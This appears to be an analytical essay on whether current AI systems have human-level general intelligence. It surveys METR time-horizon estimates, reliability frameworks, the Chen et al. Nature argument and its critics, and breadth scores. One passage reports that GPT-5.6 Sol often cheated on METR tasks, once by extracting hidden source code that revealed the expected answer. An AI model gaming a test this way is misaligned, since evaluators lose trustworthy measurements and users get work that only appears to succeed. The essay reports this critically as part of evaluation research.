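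Sampling the most promising fields is a sensible way to find out where an expensive model pays for itself, but it cannot show that a system is useful across the economy, as the pragmatist premise about breadth requires.

### How long a task a model can handle

Most of these benchmarks average over tasks of very different lengths. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead estimates how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. The model usually works several times faster.

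METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) published in a March post on its statistical methods simplifies to

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where P(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task of length *t*. The 50% horizon is *h*, since P is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which P is 0.8, which works out at *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

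METR's figures do not support Huxiu's report that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but for only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's data file had no entry for Astra in October 2026. Huxiu's numbers match those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's March post puts that model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies values from the data file, gives about 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu also misread the measure, which describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone.

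For Opus 4.6 the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The two figures imply a β of about 0.6, which means the fitted curve is very shallow. One reason is that the model occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and fitting these failures flattens the whole curve. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, which shrank the gap from tenfold to roughly fourfold. The choice of tasks matters even more. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from about 5 to 61 hours.

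Newer models are even harder to measure. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 17 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 3 hours at 80 percent. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

METR (2026) had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for judging usefulness, since a customer gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,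 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again concluded that METR's measurements were becoming harder to make even as models improved.

A long horizon is also weaker evidence of ability at real work than it seems. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and mostly involve software. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, so a 12-hour task would take a new hire 12 hours and perhaps take someone who knows the project much less. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. These limits help explain why a model with a horizon of many hours can still fall short at Epoch, where it must gather context and exercise judgment.

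### Reliability apart from accuracy

A model that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks might fail the same fifth every time, or it might fail at random. The average is the same, but the first model is much easier to work with. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others take up this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrow from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill, and divide reliability into four parts:

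- Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

They argue that gains in capability do not automatically improve any of these, so researchers need to measure them separately.

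METR's data on GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours, show why consistency should be measured separately from average success. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times in a row on only one task in 64. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those, even though its average success rate was only about 50 percent.

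Even a very capable model can have poor robustness. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between interfaces. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the higher score came from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Predictability has recently improved much faster than accuracy, at least on one test of factual knowledge. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of saying that it does not know. This rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to a still high 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points.

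Small error rates matter most in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. To finish 90 percent of the time, it would need to get 99.8 percent of the steps right. If the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, its success rate per step would rise to 99 percent and its chance of finishing to about 61 percent.

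Real agents do not follow this model closely. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Metavert finds ratios of roughly four to ten in METR's figures. Success rates therefore fall more gradually as tasks get longer than they would with a constant error rate. Part of the difference comes from METR's curve-fitting. It would also arise if some short tasks were hard for an agent and some long ones were easy, as GPT-5's results suggest. In that case, the number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will finish a task.

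### When an unreliable system is worth using

Whether a failure rate is tolerable depends largely on how long it takes to check the system's work. Suppose a person needs *h* minutes to do a task alone, instructing the system and checking its work takes *c* minutes, and the system succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average time with the system is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is less than *h* whenever *p* × *h* > *c*. This assumes that checking catches every error.

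In an invented example, a programmer needs two hours to write a script and already has automatic tests for it. Instructing the system and running the tests take 10 minutes, and the system succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the programmer writes the script by hand whenever the system fails, the average time is 10 + 0.6 × 120 = 82 minutes, which saves 38 minutes per script even though the system fails more often than it succeeds. Any success rate above about 8 percent would save some time.

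A lawyer who could write a short memo in an hour might need 50 minutes to instruct the system and read every case it cites. If the system succeeded 80 percent of the time and the lawyer wrote the memo unaided when it failed, the average would be 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 minutes, which is longer than working without it. The system would have to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to save any time.

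By the same rule, if a system has METR's 50 percent chance of success on a 12-hour task, using it saves time when instructing and checking take less than 6 hours. On a 70-minute task with 80 percent success, the limit is 56 minutes. A model can therefore save more time on long tasks that it often fails than on short ones that it usually completes, if someone can recognize the failures quickly.

Undetected errors can reverse the result. Suppose that the programmer's tests miss one failure in 20, and that each missed failure later takes 40 hours to repair. That adds about 68 minutes to the average and turns the saving of 38 minutes into a loss of 30. A tenant who relies on a chatbot's draft of a lease runs the same risk, because the tenant may not discover an error until the landlord takes advantage of it.

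The pragmatist premise therefore has to hold for particular tasks and users, which a system's average score cannot establish. Patwardhan and colleagues took a step in this direction by estimating how much time and money models could save on GDPval tasks when humans oversee them.

Developers can also reduce *c*. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Answering that question takes much less time than reviewing a site built on the wrong guess. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra also flags unsupported assumptions in legal work. That would shorten the lawyer's check, but Harvey is OpenAI's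 business partner, and its testimonial doesn't measure the time saved.

Chart-making at Epoch suits AI because a researcher can quickly see whether a chart is acceptable, the model usually gets it right on the first try, and a bad chart does little harm if someone catches it before publication. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

According to Huxiu, a small San Francisco shop run by an AI system on its own fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. New shops often lose money under human managers too, so the loss alone is weak evidence that the system managed badly. The unpaid rent and the leave approvals are stronger evidence, because a competent manager would normally get both right. No automatic test could have flagged these mistakes in advance, and the owners had to cover the losses.

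## The argument that human-level general intelligence has been reached

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence at the human level. Their argument is theoretical and concerns what general intelligence requires and whether the models' behavior is good evidence of it. They ask readers to judge machines by the same standard as people. A human manager who fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 would look bad at the job, but nobody would conclude that the manager lacked general intelligence.

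### Enough breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues first define a generally intelligent system informally, as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then spell this out as sufficient breadth (abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, practical reasoning and creative work) and sufficient depth (strong performance in those domains).

Morris and colleagues define "sufficient" by a percentile, while Chen and colleagues define it by clear cases. In their view, humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. People use many words this way, and can tell tall from short without agreeing on the height at which tall begins. But the method works well only for systems that resemble one of the clear cases. An LLM that can prove a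 theorem but has no lasting memory of doing so is not much like a person or a calculator, so classifying it still requires an argument about which resemblances matter.

Much of that argument consists of ruling requirements out. Johnson lists four things that Chen and colleagues say general intelligence does not need:

- Perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields.
- Universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task.
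- Similarity to humans, since the human brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, since humans do not have it.

No human is perfect or superintelligent, so these requirements for general intelligence are easy to drop. Dropping the requirement of universality still leaves open whether a particular missing ability matters. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin lacks a skill that other people have, and could learn it. We can infer little from this about a system that lacks an ability almost every adult has, such as remembering next month what it learned today, so each missing ability needs its own argument.

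A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought the comparison too generous to LLMs, which use far more data, memory and energy than any person. The contributor likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. But a projectile cannot steer, so the analogy works only if LLMs lack some counterpart of steering.

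### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence for general intelligence and treat no single test as decisive. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think current AI systems meet the first two tiers and that the third is unnecessary because hardly any human meets it.

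For the lowest tier, they cite an experiment by two researchers at their own university, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment). Jones and Bergen released the results in March 2025 and later added a longer version of the game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In the original version, 284 people each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human.

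When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators chose it as the human over the real person in 73 percent of its games. Without this persona, they chose it in 36 percent. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 scored 56 percent with the persona and 38 percent without. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent. A score of 50 percent would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from a person.

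The result has held up fairly well. In 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5, given the same persona, as the human 59 percent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland where judges identified the human correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner. They did somewhat better, recognizing bots 60 percent of the time.

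It is less clear that the game measures intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's parameters. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They based some of their most accurate verdicts on a witness not knowing something that an AI would know. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them appear human. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models can converse adequately, which is all the lowest tier requires. The argument that they have reached human-level general intelligence depends mostly on the expert tier.

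The superhuman tier seemed remote when the comment appeared. A contributor to Leiter Reports quoted a new paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, the solved problems were low-hanging fruit, and some solutions announced as new were already in the literature.

By the end of 2026, AI's record in mathematics was very different. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result "for now, the most important computational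 complexity result of the year".

In mathematics, AI systems now supply the kind of evidence required for the superhuman tier. This does not automatically extend to the rest of science, because a computer can check a proof line by line but cannot check a theory of disease that way. The systems behind these results are also much more powerful than what a chatbot subscriber gets. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October came from an unreleased model, and about 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Chen and colleagues' argument does not depend on the superhuman tier, so these results support it mainly by weakening the objection that LLMs can only rearrange what they have read.

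### From behavior to intelligence

Chen and colleagues argue from behavior to intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We infer that other people understand things from their conversation and from how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. LLMs provide more evidence of this kind than we usually demand of a person, so Chen and colleagues think that consistency requires the same conclusion about LLMs.

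In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that an inference should use all the available information, including where the behavior came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If the shopper learned that many people were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough.

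Probability theory offers a way to state the disagreement. Let G be the hypothesis that a system is generally intelligent and E its observed behavior. Then

odds of G given E = (odds of G beforehand) × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

Suppose, to use invented figures, the odds are even at first that a system has general intelligence. If a system without general intelligence would be a thousand times less likely to produce E than a system with it, observing E raises the odds to 1,000 to 1. But if training on a large share of everything people have written makes a system without general intelligence half as likely to produce E as a system with it, observing E raises the odds to only 2 to 1. Maudlin's point is in effect that P(E | not G) is much higher for a machine built to write like a person than for a person.

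That point is sound, and it casts no doubt on other people. It means the verdict depends on tasks where imitation helps little and on evidence about how the models work inside. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro also reconstructs Turing's game in Bayesian terms and counts such internal evidence alongside behavior. He cites studies that found world models and recognizable algorithms inside LLMs.

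Maudlin also argues, more radically, that intelligence cannot simply consist in giving the right outputs. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible typed message, and nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues can accept this argument, because they treat behavior as evidence of intelligence. No real model could work by look-up, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^200 strings of 50 words and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin agrees that the table is impossibly large, but says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers at a practical size. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

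### What LLMs might lack

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, most of which concern something that LLMs supposedly lack. The best known is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the olympiads in the expert tier already test this, since their problems are new every year. They also argue that critics who demand revolutionary discoveries are asking for more than they ask of individual people.

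A more technical version of the objection is that LLMs interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs from such a system, a prediction that failed within months. Another pointed out that the distinction breaks down when data have many dimensions. Suppose the data have 100 independent dimensions, and a new example has a 90 percent chance of falling within the range of the training data on each one. Its chance of doing so on all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Almost every new input then counts as extrapolation, and models routinely handle new inputs.

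The parrot objection therefore fails as a claim about what LLMs can do. A critic can still say that LLMs prove new theorems without understanding them, but then needs other evidence that the understanding is missing. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* suggests asking which kinds of competence LLMs have, and distinguishes skill with grammar and textual patterns from using language to pursue goals in the world with other people.

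Other critics say that LLMs have no model of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen under different conditions. Ali Hasan noted at Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese following written rules to produce fluent Chinese answers, and argued that nothing in the room understood the conversation. If Searle is right, correct predictions are not enough for understanding.

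The answer is only partly successful, even by their own undemanding standard, because a system can predict well in one area and badly in another. The economist Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum with its body parts labeled. According to a contributor to Leiter Reports, the models drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor blamed the way developers had added vision to language models and expected the fault to disappear within a few years. Failures like this are stronger evidence that a system's world model is shallow than that it has none.

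Some theorists hold that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues consider this a bias in favor of humans. They say people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that paralysis did not diminish Stephen Hawking's intelligence. These examples count against the view that limbs are essential. Will Conner replied at Daily Nous that the real requirement is the ability to adapt to feedback from the environment. Hawking had this ability all his life, and AI agents have some of it, since they can run a program, read the error message and try something else.

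Daniel Story pointed out that if general intelligence is defined as doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, it is odd to dismiss physical tasks as anthropocentric, since the definition already refers to humans. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a body is not a cognitive task, but they would then need to explain what makes a task cognitive.

Agency raises a harder problem because, as Chen and colleagues grant, LLMs do not form independent goals, and even coding agents typically act only after a user sets them a task. But they deny that intelligence needs agency, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Their argument is therefore not open to the criticism, made in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, that people who say AGI has arrived treat broad competence as evidence of agency.

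A contributor to Leiter Reports gave the best argument that general intelligence requires a system to set its own goals. General competence has to include situations where nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out what is worth doing. Another contributor replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, and that companies avoid building models with their own goals because such models would be unpredictable and unsafe.

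The oracle example shows that a system can answer well without wanting anything, so agency is not strictly required for general intelligence. But choosing what to work on is also a cognitive task, and people do it daily. A system that does it badly has a gap in its breadth, whether or not it wants anything. Epoch's tests included planning research projects, and the models' plans fell short of what Epoch expects from employees.

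LLMs also need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. This answers the objection well for skills a model already has, but poorly for skills it lacks. The slow chess player can still learn a new opening next week, whereas anything a deployed model learns while it works lasts only as long as the text or notes that record it. Researchers who define intelligence as learning efficiency would reject the comparison entirely.

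Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, by pointing out that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that machines make kinds of mistakes that people don't. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge runs out, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. The second point is overstated, because GPT-6 Astra guesses much less often than its predecessor, but it still has some merit. Both points concern how far users can rely on a model. A person who confabulated about half the time when they didn't know an answer would be a bad witness, but we would still credit them with general intelligence.

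### Would the critics' standards exclude people?

Gilestro lists tests for arguments that dismiss impressive behavior as mimicry. One is whether the critic would apply the same standard to humans. The history behind this test includes Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston whose work some readers dismissed as imitation. Gilestro does not consider a double standard enough to refute any single argument, since there can be good reasons to treat machines differently.

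This test is highly relevant to *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, in which Vannacci (2026) argues that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. We have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of human behavior, but engineers know that LLMs work by statistically optimizing their predictions of text, and this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

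No computer could meet that condition, because a complete account of its mechanism always explains its output. Neither could people, if neuroscientists gave a complete account of the brain. Most of us would then say they had explained human intelligence, not that they had shown there was none. Vannacci also makes the existing explanation sound more complete than it is. Knowing that developers trained a network to predict text does not explain what the network learned in order to do it, just as knowing that natural selection favors reproduction does not explain how anyone does algebra. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

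In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to both the definition and the inference. He argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are the tasks that need intelligence. He also argues that a list of abilities cannot distinguish real intelligence from a simulation, just as "yellowish metal" cannot distinguish gold from pyrite. Feser holds that intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, computers cannot do this, however good their output becomes, because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods we know are not magic.

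The gold example exposes a gap in the method of clear cases. People once identified gold by comparing it with samples, but whether a new lump was gold depended on what it was made of, not on how closely it resembled them. If intelligence is like gold in this respect, matching human performance does not settle whether a system is intelligent. Performance settles much more if intelligence is like flight, which birds and airplanes achieve by different means. Chen and colleagues take this second view, calling intelligence a functional property that different materials can realize, while Feser takes the first. Neither side can establish its view by pointing to what the models do.

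Feser's argument from mechanism also casts doubt on whether other people grasp meanings. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. If a system whose parts respond only to physical properties cannot grasp meanings, then neither can a brain. Feser avoids this result because he believes that human thought is not wholly physical. Readers who do not share that belief have little reason to accept his conclusion about machines.

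In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Engineers optimize LLMs to produce the signs that functionalists look for, so Salvaggio considers using those signs as evidence circular. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law.

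Students also prepare for exams, and we still learn something from their results if the questions are new, so this objection cannot apply to all training. It is strong when success means convincing somebody, as in the Turing test, but much weaker when the result has to work. Salvaggio concedes this for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. The same is true of computer-checked proofs.

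Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, argued that LLMs are less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. LLMs learn from the opinions, so they decide cases more like law students than like judges. But law students have general intelligence, and another contributor replied that the example shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

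Another letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), argues that behavioral tests may reward pattern matching. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point out that each benchmark measures a specific capability under controlled conditions. Human exams are narrow too, but people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, so it is not a double standard to ask for evidence that the same is true of machines. Their results on the unrelated tasks of the expert tier are some evidence that it is, while their uneven results at paid work are evidence against it.

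The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the question than to the answer. In *Turing cycles* (2026), Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus denies that these abilities add up to one thing that a machine either has or lacks, but does not dispute the abilities themselves. Magnus also complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence.

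Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They assume, as they think Turing would have, that humans have it. Kenny Easwaran doubted the claim about Turing on Daily Nous, noting that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

Magnus's milder view is harder for Chen and colleagues to set aside because it fits their own method. If general intelligence is a loose collection of abilities with clear cases at either end, a system with superhuman mathematical ability but no lasting memory may fall in between and cannot be classified definitively by that method. Chen and colleagues could still reasonably decide to call such a system generally intelligent, but they make a stronger claim in the subtitle of their comment, "The evidence is clear".

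## Generality as breadth of ability

Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth, but they don't quantify either. Other researchers have tried to measure breadth by listing kinds of task, grading a system on each and combining the grades. The result depends heavily on which tasks they list and how they combine the grades.

### How wide is "general"?

Morris and colleagues' grid grades AI systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English essays are compared only with those of literate, fluent adults. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level (the 50th percentile). They ranked only as "Emerging AGI" overall because the rating depends on performance across most tasks, and they were much worse at mathematics and at getting facts right. Morris and colleagues thought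 the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter corresponded to the Exceptional level (the 99th percentile).

The grid has several levels of performance but only two columns for generality. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program and a self-driving car both count as narrow, although driving takes many more skills.

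It is also unclear how broad a system's abilities must be to place it in the general column. The definition of Competent AGI mentions only "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect a future benchmark to require a very high share, though probably below 100 percent, and they decline to set a figure. A system that met the standard on 70 percent of tasks would satisfy the definition but probably fall short of the benchmark.

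Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: a single task, such as one game. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is their example.
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving. They put Waymo's self-driving cars here.
- G.3: several domains that call on different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this grade.
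- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: every human cognitive task.

These grades separate the car from the game program, but they are coarse for the systems people disagree about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could use tools and work through longer tasks than ChatGPT-3.5, yet the two share a grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the improvement on separate scales for autonomy, goal complexity and impact on the world. Whether a system moves from "several" domains to "the majority" also depends on how someone divides human thought into domains. A chatbot reaches a majority more easily if reading, writing and conversation count as three domains rather than one.

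### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the list of domains in *A Definition of AGI* from psychology. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their coauthors include Marcus, who denies that AGI has arrived, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory they rely on.

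That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists derived it from about a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and use the other ten for machines. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100.

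| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
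| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
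| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Neither model earned a point on the tests for memory storage, which involve tasks most adults find easy, such as recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film they saw last weekend. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, on visual reasoning, and on adaptation, which includes tasks like sorting cards by an unstated rule that the player must work out from feedback alone.

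Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers disguise the memory gap by feeding models very long inputs, one of the workarounds they call "capability contortions". But their definition consists of tasks, and an agent that finds an address from yesterday in a notes file has done the task. Todd expected an agent running on GPT-5.4 to beat 57 percent, especially through better memory, though he doubted it would reach 100. Whether that gain would count depends on the evaluator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists several choices that the method leaves open, including the conditions for memory, the weights and the rule for combining scores.

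Nobody appears to have published an official score for a later model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* used their published scores. The 57 percent score therefore describes a product that is more than a year old. One reason for the lack of newer scores may be that the definition is a set of task descriptions without automatic grading, so someone has to judge the results.

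The Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, is more current. In June 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5 at 162, and *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Scores have risen steadily, but no point on the scale marks the ability of a well-educated adult.

Even the 57 percent is hard to interpret as a distance from human level, because Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for models, not people. They explain that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates would presumably fall short. A blind graduate could not score above 90, because visual processing is worth 10 points.

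### What an average hides

Suppose one system scores 100 percent on five abilities and zero on five others, while a second system scores 50 percent on all ten. Both average 50 percent, and which is more general depends on the passing score for each ability. If the passing score is 80 percent, the first system passes on five abilities and the second passes on none. If it is 40 percent, the first still passes on five, but the second passes on all ten.

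The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, treats strengths as compensation for weaknesses. A geometric mean does so much less. With ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

The even system still gets 50, but the uneven one gets zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. A less extreme system, with five scores of 90 and five of 10, has an arithmetic mean of 50 and a geometric mean of 30.

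Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, since a person with very poor memory cannot make up for it with a large vocabulary. Fourati uses a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

*M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Low scores reduce the result more as *p* decreases. Fourati's final score averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On an earlier set of scores, this gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent, whereas GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58 percent.

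Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent while having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. Fourati's formula addresses this problem by lowering the total, so a system that was perfect at everything except memory storage would score about 38 percent.

However, the stricter scores are very sensitive to results at or near zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks and reports a mean of 16 percent. Using one billionth instead would give about 8 percent, and one thousandth about 31 percent. Nothing about GPT-5 makes one of these replacements more correct than the others. This sensitivity also makes small gains look much larger than they are. Fourati simulates a future model that differs from GPT-5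 only in scoring 30 percent on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 percent to about 55 percent.

The penalty can also be applied to ever narrower abilities, with no natural place to stop. Fourati recalculates the scores within each ability and finds that GPT-5's auditory processing score drops from 60 percent to nearly zero, because the model recognized speech perfectly but failed the rhythm and music tests. Many well-educated adults cannot keep a beat, so if one zero rules out general intelligence, dividing abilities more finely will eventually rule out everyone.

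Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's 24 percent score, noting that the model scored 10 to 18 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and the puzzle score would change if the designers made the puzzles easier.

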